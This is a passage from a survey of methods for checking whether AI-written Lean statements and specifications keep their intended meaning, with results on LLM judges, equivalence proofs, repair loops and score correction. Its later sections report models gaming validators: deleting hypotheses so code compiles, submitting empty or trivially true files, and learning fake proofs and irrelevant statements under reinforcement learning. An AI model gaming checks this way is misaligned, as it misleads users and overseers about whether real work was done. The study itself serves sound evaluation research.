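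Σ (1 + |k|)^(m + 1 − r)

In two dimensions, this sum is finite if the exponent is below −2. The written proof takes r = m + 4, which gives an exponent of −3. The corresponding Lean theorem takes r = m + 5, which gives −4, so it assumes more about F than the lemma does. Both sums are finite and the written bound looks correct, but Lean has checked only the weaker version, which was evidently enough for the theorem.

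The second mismatch is more fundamental and occurs in the proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. In equation 10.19, the written proof bounds a term involving the pressure, using the size of the difference between the two solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and neither bound can simply replace the other. To obtain its bound, the written proof cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof instead uses a special case that is easy to prove directly, along with another inequality to cover what the special case leaves out. Perhaps this was less work than formalising the published theorem.

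Bastounis and colleagues found these places through slow manual checking, though GPT-6 Astra also identified both in about three minutes each when they told it where to look. They attribute the mismatches to how an AI system produces a formal proof. The system revises the Lean code, using the written proof as a guide, until Lean accepts it. No step compares the accepted code with the written argument, and if that argument contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

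How much this matters depends on what a reader wants. Hales counts the Navier–Stokes result among the theorems that have been formalised, and the objection doesn't contradict that. The Lean code could also pass all four of Buzzard's tests, because none of them is about the written proof. But a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere, as the paper states it, can't rely on the Lean code to support it, and someone reading the paper for its ideas could learn a faulty argument. Bastounis and colleagues therefore want written proofs of this kind to go through ordinary peer review, whatever Lean has accepted.

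### Can a program resolve every ambiguity?

Bastounis and colleagues also claim more generally that no AI system can translate all mathematics faithfully, because it would have to resolve ambiguities that no algorithm can resolve. In their example, a textbook lists infinitely many polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. For one of these, the author defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

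The remark is trivial if *n* exists, but the equation may have a solution for every natural number, in which case there is no such *n* and the remark refers to nothing. Deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution is as hard as the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can answer in every case. Deciding whether some *n* leaves the equation without a solution is harder, and even a machine that could solve the halting problem would sometimes fail to decide this. Bastounis and colleagues construct further examples that are harder by any number of steps.

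Lean gives no warning either. Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The equation x + y = n always has the solution x = n, y = 0. The textbook's *n* doesn't exist, but a Lean translation will set it to 0 and r to 1, and the identity will compile and have a proof.

The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that no translator can be right about every possible text. It doesn't predict how often a translator will fail on the texts people write. Similarly, no program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they are equivalent, but SpotIt still found hundreds of pairs that differ. The result about translators also applies to human reviewers, unless they can do something that no algorithm can.

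A translator could add the existence of *n* as an explicit assumption and report that the author never proved it, without deciding whether *n* exists. This changes the text, so a strict judge might not call it a translation, but the reviewer then knows the right question to ask. Browning and colleagues handled gaps in the *Annals* papers in much the same way. They added the missing hypotheses, listed them, and wrote to the authors when they couldn't tell what a theorem was supposed to mean.

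## Automatic checks of meaning

Experts can't read everything that AI models now write, so researchers have built programs to judge meaning in their place. Most of this work concerns Lean statements. The main methods are:

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | The request and the artefact | A grade and a reason | Rejects correct artefacts written in an unusual way |
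| Equivalence proof | The artefact and a trusted reference | A proof that they are equivalent, or nothing | Finds no proof although the two are equivalent |
| Round trip | The artefact, translated into English and back | Whether the old and new versions agree | Misses whatever the first translation left out |
| Static checker | The artefact alone | Warnings about risky expressions | Warns about harmless code and overlooks missing conditions |
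| Tests and mutants | A specification, a correct program and altered copies of it | How many programs the specification judges correctly | Misses faults that none of the altered copies exposes |
| Prover | The statement alone | A proof, or nothing | Proves statements that are too weak |

### How well LLM judges agree with people

An LLM judge is the closest substitute for a human reader because, like a human, it compares the artefact with the request. Zhang and colleagues gave each judge a textbook statement, its Lean translation and the result of compiling it, and the judge returned a grade from 0 to 10 with a short explanation. A 10 means the meanings match, a 9 allows a tiny mismatch, and grades of 4 to 6 are for code that compiles but has a flaw such as a missing key hypothesis. A translation passes if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro give it at least 9.

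The team compared this rule's results with its human reviewers' verdicts on translations by its own agent and by the AI system Aristotle. The rule agreed with the majority of reviewers on 54 of Aristotle's 59 translations (91.5%). LeanScorer, an earlier method in which an LLM grades the premises and conclusions of a statement separately, agreed on 45 (76.3%).

| Rule and system | Acceptances that people confirmed | Rejections that people confirmed |
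|---|---|---|
| Two judges, agent | 67 of 70 (95.7%) | 54 of 67 (80.6%) |
| Two judges, Aristotle | 44 of 46 (95.7%) | 10 of 13 (76.9%) |
| LeanScorer, Aristotle | 36 of 39 (92.3%) | 9 of 20 (45.0%) |

LeanScorer's acceptances were nearly as reliable, but it rejected 11 faithful translations, compared with three for the two judges. Some of the difference may come from the underlying models, since LeanScorer ran on DeepSeek-V3, which is older than GPT-5.2.

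The 10 confirmed rejections for Aristotle overstate the judges' accuracy, because six of those translations did not compile and were therefore wrong under the scoring rules regardless of their meaning. People confirmed only four of the seven rejections that depended on the judges.

One of the 44 confirmed acceptances later turned out to be wrong. The Lean code described a series using Mathlib's `HasSum`, which requires absolute convergence for real numbers, but the textbook did not assume absolute convergence. For example, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to log 2 but has no sum under `HasSum`. Both judges and two of the three reviewers had missed the error. Correcting the label lowers the agreement to 53 of 59.

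The agent's results give rough estimates of the rule's two error rates. Three of the 70 accepted translations in the sample were wrong. At that rate, about 6 of all 131 accepted translations are wrong. About 60 wrong translations compiled, so the false acceptance rate is about 9%, although with only three errors in the sample it could be between about 4% and 22%. The rule rejected 13 of about 138 faithful translations, which is also about 9%. Its rejections are less trustworthy than its acceptances mainly because the agent produced more than twice as many faithful translations as wrong ones.

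Many wrongly rejected translations state the theorem in an unusual but correct way. All the reviewers accepted a translation of the theorem that every contractible space is connected and has trivial homotopy groups, but Gemini gave it 5. GPT-5.2 also gave false reasons. It marked down a statement about the group generated by a swap and a 3-cycle, claiming that the Lean code had the inverse of the right cycle. The code had the right cycle, and the inverse would have generated the same group. GPT-5.2 also gave 10 to one model's translation and 2 to an identical one from another model.

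Missing background knowledge does not seem to explain the wrong rejections. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 regrade 16 wrongly rejected translations, three times each, with and without the Mathlib definitions each translation used. It accepted the same eight either way.

### Why two judges are not much better than one

Suppose each of two judges wrongly accepts 10% of bad translations. If their errors were independent, only 1% of bad translations would get past both. If they always made the same mistakes, the second judge would catch nothing the first had missed, and 10% would still get through.

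The judges' mistakes seem to overlap a lot. Across all the systems and tool settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. This is weak evidence by itself, since most of those translations are probably faithful and two good judges ought to accept them. But the expert who checked the agent read 72 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted and found three wrong, all of which Gemini had also accepted. Gemini had rejected two of the 72, both faithful, so in this small sample requiring its approval as well would have removed two faithful translations and no wrong ones.

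A third judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with 120 of the agent's 131 acceptances, so the results do not depend entirely on the first two models. However, its errors may also overlap with theirs.

### Harder mathematics

Most of the statements in that study come from undergraduate textbooks. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collects about 52,000 definitions, theorems, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks. It also includes MA-Align, a test for judges made up of 200 Lean translations that compile, each labelled as faithful or not. The table compares accuracy on MA-Align and on two easier tests. CriticLean is a family of models trained to judge Lean translations, and the numbers in brackets are sizes in billions of parameters.

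| Judge | ConsistencyCheck | CriticLeanBench | MA-Align definitions | MA-Align statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticLean (14B) | 81.7% | 84.4% | 68% | 56% |
| CriticLean (32B) | 82.6% | 86.4% | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1% | 79.0% | 86% | 80% |

The team chose the 200 translations to make the two labels more balanced, so guessing would be right roughly half the time. The smaller CriticLean model did little better than guessing on statements, despite scoring over 80% on the easier tests. GPT-5.2 did much better, but its prompt contained examples from MathAtlas, which probably helped.

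Patel and colleagues nevertheless used the larger CriticLean model to score their benchmark, partly because GPT-5.2 is expensive. Their main result, that the best system translated only 9.8% of theorem statements correctly, therefore depends on a judge that was wrong about a quarter of the statements in MA-Align.

### Judges that point to the error

Besides grading a statement, the judge introduced in *FormalRx* names the type of error, marks the faulty code so a reviewer knows where to look, and proposes a correction. To train it, the team had Claude Sonnet 4 insert errors of 28 types into correct Lean statements. They kept the altered statements that compiled and had the model check the labels in a second pass.

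On 7,030 test items made in the same way, the largest version of the judge located the error correctly 75% of the time and corrected it 73% of the time. Its verdict on whether a statement was faithful was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 82.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66.6% for LeanScorer. About three quarters of the test statements contain errors, so a program that called every statement unfaithful would give the right verdict about 75% of the time.

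The judge did worse on errors that nobody had inserted deliberately. On ConsistencyCheck, where roughly two thirds of the statements are faithful, it was right 70.2% of the time, and 45% of the statements it flagged were faithful. GPT-5-mini, with no special training for the task, was right 84.0% of the time. The errors that Claude inserted are probably not typical of the errors translators make. A proposed correction can still save a reviewer time.

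### Equivalence proofs

If a trusted Lean statement P already exists, a program can try to prove that P implies the new statement Q and that Q implies P. If Lean accepts both proofs, P and Q are logically equivalent, and this result doesn't depend on an LLM's judgment.

Any two true theorems imply each other, so proving each from the other doesn't show that they mean the same thing. For example, the inequality √(xy) ≤ (x + y)/2 holds for non-negative numbers, and so does the weaker version with the brackets missing, √(xy) ≤ x + y/2. A prover can derive the first from the second simply by proving the first from scratch. BEq, the method that Zhang and colleagues adapted, therefore requires each proof to use the statement it starts from, though a proof could in principle use it in a step that doesn't matter.

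The textbooks had no Lean statements, so the team instead used 40 of the agent's translations that the expert had confirmed. They compared these with accepted translations of the same statements by versions of the agent that had different sets of tools, which gave 183 pairs. For each pair, Lean first searched for a short proof, and if that failed, a language model tried up to eight times.

| Pairs | Proved equivalent | No proof found |
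|---|---|---|
| Same code after standardising its form | 46 | 0 |
| Different code | 67 | 70 |
| All | 113 (61.7%) | 70 (38.3%) |

The 70 pairs without a proof may still be equivalent. The search stops after a fixed amount of effort, and the model that wrote the proofs, InternLM2-Math-Plus-20B, is small and old. A better prover would probably settle more pairs. Showing that two statements differ requires a case in which one holds and the other fails, like the databases that SpotIt constructs for SQL queries. Counting every unproved pair as a wrong translation would reject many correct translations, especially those that take a different approach from the reference.

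A faulty reference translation can also make it impossible to prove equivalence. Zhang and colleagues compared newer models' translations with ones that people had approved. They could not prove equivalence for a statement about the Riemann integral because the approved version used the Lebesgue integral, which exists for more functions.

### Round-trip translation

Round-trip translation does not need a reference. Amrollahi and colleagues applied it to 227 legal rules, 150 from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. Their program works as follows:

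1. A model translates the rule into a logical formula.
2. The model translates the formula back into English, without seeing the original rule.
3. The model translates the new English text into a second formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.
5. If they differ, an LLM judge looks at all the texts and formulas and decides which translation first went wrong. A model repairs that translation and redoes the later ones, for up to three rounds.

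All the formulas use a fixed list of predicates, such as whether a vehicle is on a roadway at a given time. This prevents two correct formulas from using different names for the same predicate.

Suppose a rule requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing lights unless the bus is on a separate roadway. If the first formula leaves out the exception, the English version made from it will too, and so will the second formula. The solver will then report that the two formulas are equivalent.

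This weakness is built into the method, because the second formula depends on the original rule only through the first formula, and the solver is not given the rule. If steps 2 and 3 worked perfectly, every rule would pass, however bad the first translation was. The check is informative only to the extent that rules that are hard to translate the first time also cause errors in later steps. The judge in step 5 reads the original rule, but only if the formulas disagree.

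The check can also flag a correct formula as wrong. For some rules with exceptions, step 2 restated the exception as a positive rule, and step 3 then produced a formula with the inverted meaning, which would not match a correct first formula.

Before repairs, the two formulas were equivalent for between 45% and 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the legal code. When the same model performed every step, repairs raised this to between 79% and 86%. To test whether equivalence was related to meaning, the team used a small language model to compare each original rule with the English version from step 2. Across all the set-ups, it classed the two texts as unrelated or contradictory for 16.2% of the rules that passed the solver's check and 28.7% of those that failed. The small model assesses legal text only crudely, so the difference between these percentages is more informative than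 either one alone.

One of the researchers also compared 25 formulas with the original rules, without knowing the solver's verdicts:

| Solver's verdict | Faithful | One detail wrong | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Not equivalent | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The difference is in the right direction but could easily be due to chance. Eight of the 11 failures were false alarms, so a reviewer who read only the rules that failed would mostly find faithful formulas.

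The repairs also showed that an LLM judge can be very sensitive to its instructions. GPT-5.2 initially had instructions to examine the three translations in order and stop at the first fault, and it attributed 84% of the traffic rules that failed to the first translation. The share fell to 9% when the instructions were to consider all three together.

### Static checkers and LLM audits

A static checker searches an artefact for patterns that often cause problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote 12 such checkers for Lean. When a checker finds a subtraction a − b in the natural numbers, for example, it tries to prove from the theorem's assumptions that b ≤ a. It issues a warning only if the proof fails.

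In the problem about the sets M and N, this checker would find b² − 4b and try to prove that 4b ≤ b². It would fail, because the inequality is false when b is 1, 2 or 3, the values for which Lean's subtraction changes the problem. Other checkers look for division by a number that might be zero, or for square roots of numbers that might be negative. Two can prove that a statement is defective. One searches for a counterexample among small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. The other tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions, which would show that the statement is vacuous.

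The team ran the checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked proof of a defect. Both totals include duplicates, because several versions are copies or subsets of others. Half of the 398 are axioms in the files of one benchmark, ProverBench. An axiom is a serious fault because a model can cite it instead of proving something, but the theorem may still be stated correctly. Only 79 of the 398 are counterexamples.

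Many of the remaining warnings are false alarms, because the assumption that makes an expression safe may be somewhere the checker doesn't look, such as in the definition of a type. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 review the warnings about ProverBench, and it dismissed 35% of them. But in a separate test on 55 warnings that people had labelled, it dismissed seven of the 42 that were real problems.

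Static checkers of this kind cannot detect that a translation omits part of the problem, because they do not take the original problem as input. The team therefore also tested LLMs as auditors. They took 92 problems from four benchmarks and asked about six types of error in each, for a total of 552 questions. For each question, they gave the models the original problem, the Lean statement, a description of one type of error and three examples.

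*Recall* is the share of real errors that a model finds, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are right. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.24, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.87 and 0.30. GPT-5.2's figures imply that the set contained about 80 errors and that the model found more than 70 of them but raised about 240 false alarms. Some of these alarms may still have been useful, because the models had to answer "no" if a statement had an error of a different type. A model that noticed a real error but put it in the wrong category therefore got no credit.

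Both models were much better at detecting missing conditions and wrong definitions than mistakes in logical structure. With such low precision, an LLM audit can only suggest what a person should check. Such audits can still be very useful, since newer models found 11 wrong statements in AnnalsChallenge that experts had already reviewed.

### Tests and mutants

Researchers can test a specification on a correct program and on *mutants*, which are copies of that program with small changes. The share of correct results that the specification accepts measures its soundness, in Lahiri's sense, and the share of mutants it rejects measures its completeness.

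Recall the Dafny specification for the common elements of two arrays, which forbade repeats and stray elements but let the result leave out common ones. Suppose the inputs are [1, 2, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]:

| Program | Result | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | [2, 3] | Accepts | Accepts |
| Always returns an empty list | [] | Accepts | Rejects |
| Stops at the first match | [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
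| Keeps repeats | [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| Returns the first input without repeats | [1, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |

The original specification is sound on this input but rejects only two of the four mutants. Both mutants it accepts leave out common elements, so the flaw in the specification is that it allows such omissions.

The score depends on the choice of mutants. With only the last two mutants in the table, the original specification would get full marks. A mutant can also turn out to be correct. If a mutant returned [3, 2] and the request didn't require a particular order, a specification that accepted the mutant would lose a point unfairly.

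The choice of test inputs also matters. The faulty specification for the longest string in a list, which no program can satisfy on ["a", "a"], would look sound if no test list contained its longest string twice.

Somebody also has to decide what the correct program is. If the same model writes both the specification and the tests, it may misinterpret the request in the same way both times. For example, if it interprets "remove duplicates" as dropping every number that appears more than once, its specification and tests could agree perfectly, and the user would still get the wrong function.

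### Provability is a different question

Provers can prove vacuous statements and fail to prove hard but faithful ones, so neither success nor failure is strong evidence of whether a statement has its intended meaning. The way a statement is written also affects whether a prover succeeds.

In *FormalEvolve*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) made many Lean translations of each problem and gave them to the same prover with the same limit on attempts. The prover's success varied substantially, even among translations that compiled and that an LLM judge rated faithful. Faithful statements can differ in their types or in how they arrange their assumptions, and one form may be much easier for the prover to prove. Keeping only the statements that a prover could prove would therefore discard some faithful translations and keep any that were trivially easy.

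Lu and colleagues therefore keep several different translations of each problem. They allow up to 100 model calls per problem and count a problem as translated if at least one result compiles and passes the judge. By this measure, their system translated 84.9% of the undergraduate mathematics problems in ProofNet and 58.0% of the combinatorics problems in CombiBench.

Counting the best of many attempts gives the judge more chances to accept a bad translation, which is a good reason for the manual audits that Lu and colleagues added. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 9% of bad translations, as the two-judge rule seems to do, and a system produces ten different bad translations of a problem and no good one. If the judge's errors were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. Bad translations of the same problem often share a mistake, so the real figure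 would probably be lower, but it would still be well above 9%.

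## When the validator guides the model

The checks described so far run after the model has finished writing. Many systems also run a check during the work, sending its error messages back to the model and asking for another attempt. With this feedback, far more of the artefacts are valid, but a model that rewrites an artefact until it passes may change what the artefact means.

### The repair loop

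In a *repair loop*, the model writes a draft, the validator returns the errors in it, and the model rewrites the draft until it passes or the attempts run out. Constrained decoding instead blocks invalid text token by token as the model writes.

Suppose a user wants a Lean statement that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, and the model writes:

```lean
theorem odd_of_prime (n : ℕ) (hp : IsPrime n) (h2 : 2 < n) :
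    Odd n := by sorry
```

Lean reports an error at `IsPrime`, because Mathlib's name for this property is `Nat.Prime`. Two edits would remove the error:

| Edit | Compiles | What the statement now means |
|---|---|---|
| Replace `IsPrime` with `Nat.Prime` | Yes | Every prime greater than 2 is odd |
| Delete `(hp : IsPrime n)` | Yes | Every number greater than 2 is odd |

To fix the error correctly, the model has to remember or look up the right name, but it can also remove the error by deleting the condition, which requires no knowledge. The new statement is false (4 is even), but the loop stops because nobody has asked for a proof. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) write in *SAGE* that models often repair compilation errors by deleting hypotheses or making them trivial. Similarly, an SQL query that filters on a nonexistent column will run once the filter is deleted.

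### What compiler feedback adds

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by running their GPT-5.2 agent on the same 227 textbook statements with all eight on/off combinations of its three tools: compiler feedback, search, and drafts from the translation model Herald. "Accepted" again means that the statement compiled and satisfied both LLM judges.

| Other tools | Compiled, no feedback | Accepted, no feedback | Compiled, feedback | Accepted, feedback |
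|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 203 | 127 |
| Herald | 65 | 56 | 207 | 122 |
| Search | 109 | 80 | 189 | 132 |
| Both | 121 | 84 | 198 | 131 |

Feedback on its own turned 90 failed statements into accepted ones and lost only 8 that had been accepted. It also raised the number of statements that compiled but failed the judges from 9 to 76, so the accepted share of compiling statements fell from 83% to 63%. Averaged over the four rows, feedback added 49.3 percentage points to the compilation rate and 27.2 to the acceptance rate, which widened the gap between them by 22.1 points. Nearly half of the extra compiling statements therefore failed the judges, although some of those were probably faithful.

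The rule for ending a run may be part of the cause. A run ends as soon as a draft compiles, or after 24 steps. The prompt tells the agent to check the meaning before it finishes, but nothing enforces this.

Search made the agent less dependent on trial and error. Adding search to an agent that already had feedback cut its calls to the compiler by about 30%, the compilation rate by 5.1 points and the gap by 8.1 points. Perhaps an agent that can look up the right definition has less reason to avoid using it. The acceptance rate rose by 3.1 points, which could be chance, but this small net change combines larger gains and losses. For example, adding search to feedback alone gained 30 acceptances and lost 25.

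The gap also depends on the model. With all three tools, an agent based on Gemini-2.5-Pro had 64.8% of its statements accepted and a gap of 11.0 points. For the agent based on GPT-5.2, the figures were 57.7% and 29.5 points. With the newest models, about 95% of these statements compile at the first attempt, so a repair loop has little to fix unless the mathematics is harder.

Long runs had much worse results than short ones:

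| Steps in the run | Accepted, with feedback | Accepted, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 82.9% | 34.5% |
| 3–5 | 68.3% | 38.5% |
| 6–9 | 62.8% | 29.1% |
| 10–12 | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| 13–18 | 42.0% | 28.8% |
| 19–24 | 11.5% | 18.9% |

The table doesn't show that repeated rewriting gradually loses the intended meaning. The final drop to 11.5% comes largely from runs that never compiled, which made up 111 of the 908 runs with feedback. If all 111 were in the longest group, then 46 runs in that group compiled and the judges accepted 18 of them (39%), close to the rate for 13–18 steps.

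The steadier decline before that may simply reflect difficulty, because easy statements compile early and the long runs are mostly on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues judged only the final drafts, so we can't tell from their data whether earlier drafts were more faithful. A long run is still a good reason for a person to read the result.

### Five rules and five ways around them

If a compiling file can be worthless, an obvious response is to add rules about what the file must contain. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, describes how this went in AViD Journal, a project that tries to determine automatically whether the theorems in a mathematics paper are new. The system first has to translate the theorems into Lean, and it returns compiler errors to the model for up to 30 rounds. During development, five kinds of failure appeared in succession:

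| What the model produced | Why it passed |
|---|---|
| An empty file | A file with no content has no errors |
| `def CongruentNumber := True` | The file now had to contain a declaration, and this is one |
| A correct definition but no theorem | The prompt now warned against trivial definitions, and this one wasn't trivial |
| A definition with `sorry` as its content | The definition had a name and a type, and the check missed the `sorry` inside |
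| Half of an "if and only if" theorem | Everything in the file was correct |

In the first test, all five outputs were empty files. The definition in the second row is supposed to describe congruent numbers, which are whole numbers that are the area of a right triangle with rational sides. For example, 6 is congruent because it is the area of the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. Setting the definition to `True` makes every number congruent.

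Some of these failures have simple remedies. A complete ban on `sorry` would reject every statement without a proof, but a program can count the placeholders. Hirtz and colleagues allow exactly one, at the end of the main statement. This rule would catch the definition in the fourth row but not the missing half of the theorem, because the file alone doesn't show that the original had two halves.

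Porto later compared the original theorems with seven outputs that had passed, and found four of the outputs faithful. Of the three unfaithful ones, one had a `sorry` in its central definition, one gave only one direction of an equivalence, and one made a probability problem trivial. Seven outputs and one reviewer are too few to estimate an error rate, and the four faithful outputs came from papers that Porto had also used to choose the translation model.

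Porto concludes that human auditing is unavoidable. The five failures support this conclusion for rules that check only the Lean file. An LLM judge that also reads the original theorem could detect when half of it is missing from the file, though the judge would also make mistakes.

### Feedback on meaning

A repair loop can include such a judge. In Hirtz and colleagues' system, Sage, the model Qwen3.6-27B writes the Lean statement and, with a separate prompt, compares it with the original problem. It lists conditions that are missing, wrong or added, and suggests a correction. The loop ends early only if the statement compiles and this guiding judge approves it.

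Sage is also designed to prevent *answer leakage*. Suppose a problem asks for the number n with 4ⁿ = 64². A translator that hasn't seen the solution can state that exactly one such n exists and leave the prover to find it. But a model may solve the problem itself and write a theorem that n = 6. If it had guessed 5, the theorem would still have compiled, even though it was false.

Hirtz and colleagues tested this on 300 competition problems, nearly all of which ask for an answer. They compared a model that translates each problem in one step with a chain of four stages, in which one stage restates the question as a claim before another writes any Lean:

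| Translation | Feedback | Answer leakage | Accepted | Accepted, no leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | None | 72.6% | 40.0% | 11.3% |
| One step | Compiler | 76.4% | 49.0% | 13.7% |
| One step | Compiler and meaning | 70.9% | 55.3% | 18.0% |
| Four stages | None | 1.0% | 29.7% | 29.7% |
| Four stages | Compiler | 2.7% | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| Four stages | Compiler and meaning (Sage) | 2.7% | 50.3% | 48.7% |

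In the paper's headline comparison, leakage fell from 70.9% in the one-step system to 2.7% in the four-stage system. The four stages caused this drop, since both systems had feedback on meaning, and the four-stage system kept leakage at 1.0% even with no feedback at all. Telling the one-step model not to solve the problems only reduced leakage from 72.6% to 63.0%. In the four-stage system, feedback on meaning raised the share of accepted statements without leakage from 42.0% to 48.7%.

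Leakage matters because many of the guesses were wrong. In the one-step system with both kinds of feedback, 98 of the 202 leaked answers were false. But leaving the answer open can make the formal statement too easy to prove. If a problem asks for all solutions of an equation, a prover can satisfy "there is a set containing exactly the solutions" by naming the set of solutions, without finding any of them.

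The acceptance figures come from a different model, Gemma4-31B, which had to approve a statement four times out of four. It also identified the leaked answers. The importance of using a separate judge is clearest in another experiment, in which the one-step system received the solutions as well as the problems:

| Feedback | Approved by the guiding judge | Approved by the separate judge |
|---|---|---|
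| Compiler | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Compiler and meaning | 96.3% | 76.3% |

All of these statements also compiled. Feedback on meaning raised the guiding judge's approval rate by 23 percentage points and the separate judge's by 2, an increase of six problems out of 300 that could be chance. The loop revises each statement until the guiding judge approves it, so the approved statements include any that the judge accepted by mistake. If Hirtz and colleagues had used the same judge to score the results, they would have reported near-perfect translation.

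A scoring judge similar to the guide poses a milder form of the same risk. Any error that both judges miss will remain after the loop and be counted as a success. Even different models make some of the same mistakes, as the section on automatic checks of meaning explains, so Gemma4-31B is only partly independent of Qwen.

Gemma4-31B's verdicts are also biased against Sage. The examples in its instructions favour explicit answers, and when it rejected Sage's translations of problems without solutions, it cited the open form as a fault 76.8% of the time. The 50.3% in the earlier table is therefore probably too low.

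Some evidence doesn't depend on an LLM judge. Three people who know Lean compared Sage's statements of 30 Olympiad problems with those of Goedel-Formalizer-V2, a model trained for translation. They didn't know which system had written which statement. A majority of them preferred Sage's statement on 12 problems and the other model's on none, and most of the rest were ties. This is good evidence for Sage as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the feedback on meaning contributed.

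### Training on a validator's verdict

A repair loop changes one artefact at a time, but training can turn a shortcut into a habit. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each task, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely in future. A common method gives each attempt this weight:

weight = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

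Suppose the reward is 1 if a Lean statement compiles and 0 if it doesn't, and the model makes ten attempts at a difficult theorem. Six are real translations, of which two compile. The other four just state that 1 = 1, and all four compile. The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so an attempt that compiles gets a weight of +0.82 and one that fails gets −1.22:

| Attempts | Compiled | Average weight |
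|---|---|---|
| 6 real translations | 2 | −0.54 |
| 4 statements that 1 = 1 | 4 | +0.82 |

The compiler gives the same reward to a faithful translation and to an irrelevant statement such as 1 = 1. The irrelevant statement is easier to produce, so training would push the model towards writing it. With any validator, if a kind of error passes the check and is easier to produce than a correct answer, training will favour the error.

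Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *FormaRL* that when they rewarded a model only for writing statements that compiled, it soon learned to write the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. When they rewarded it only for passing an LLM's check of meaning, it copied the English wording of the problem into its response.

Requiring both checks worked much better, raising a small model's success rate on undergraduate problems from 4.0% to 26.2%. Huang and colleagues sensibly scored these results with a different judge from the one they used in training, but that judge accepted about a fifth of deliberately corrupted statements from the same set of problems. *ReForm* (2025) uses a similar reward and adds a separate one for accurate criticism of the model's own drafts.

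Models can take similar shortcuts when writing software specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for the Dafny condition `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. Otherwise it could earn more than a serious specification that failed verification, and the model might learn to prefer it. *AuXSpec* (2026) has rules against `sorry`, added axioms and other ways to make an output compile without the intended checks.

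Some teams train models on examples that a verifier has accepted, instead of using rewards. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes several such systems. Models trained this way can learn the same shortcuts, because an empty specification that passes the verifier becomes a training example.

Even proof checking can have gaps that a model learns to exploit during training. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that its model learned to write fake Lean proofs that passed the developers' checks. The developers wrote a program to analyse the structure of each proof, added it to the reward, and resumed training from an earlier point, after which the model produced far fewer fakes. A repair like this covers only the tricks that somebody has noticed. To find others, a team needs a check that is not part of the reward, such as people reading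 a random sample of the outputs.

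## What the disagreement says about measured capability

A benchmark score is the share of a model's outputs that a check accepted, so it depends on the check's errors as well as the model's. If the check's error rates are known, one can estimate the share of correct outputs from the score.

### Correcting a score

Suppose a share *s* of a model's outputs is correct. The check passes a share *m* of the wrong outputs (false acceptances) and fails a share *f* of the correct ones (false rejections). Correct outputs then contribute (1 − f)s to the accepted share, and wrong ones contribute m(1 − s). Adding the two gives the observed share *a*:

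a = m + (1 − f − m)s

Solving for *s* gives:

s = (a − m) / (1 − f − m)

If a model scores 80% on a check with m = 0.05 and f = 0.10, then its true success rate s is 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88, which is about 8 percentage points higher than its score.

With this check, a perfect model would score 90% and a model that was always wrong would score 5%. The score is too high for weaker models, those with *s* below m/(m + f), which is one third here, and too low for models with *s* above that.

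Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges, but it works for any check that accepts or rejects. METR in effect used the formula with m = 0 and f = 0.32 when it divided maintainers' approval rates by 0.68.

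The formula assumes that *m* and *f* come from reliable human labels and that 1 − f − m is positive, meaning the check does better than chance. It also assumes that the check's chance of error depends only on whether the output is correct, so the check must not, for example, reject one model's correct outputs more often than another's.

### When the error rates differ between models

Suppose model A is right 88% of the time and model B 92%. The check wrongly rejects 10% of A's correct outputs but 20% of B's, perhaps because B often writes correct answers in an unusual form. With m = 0.05 for both, their scores are:

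| Model | Truly correct | Score | Corrected with A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| B | 92% | 74.0% | 81.2% |

B is four points better than A but scores 5.8 points lower. Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens this false difference to 6.8 points. The formula divides by 1 − f − m, so it magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, and it does so more when the judge is less accurate.

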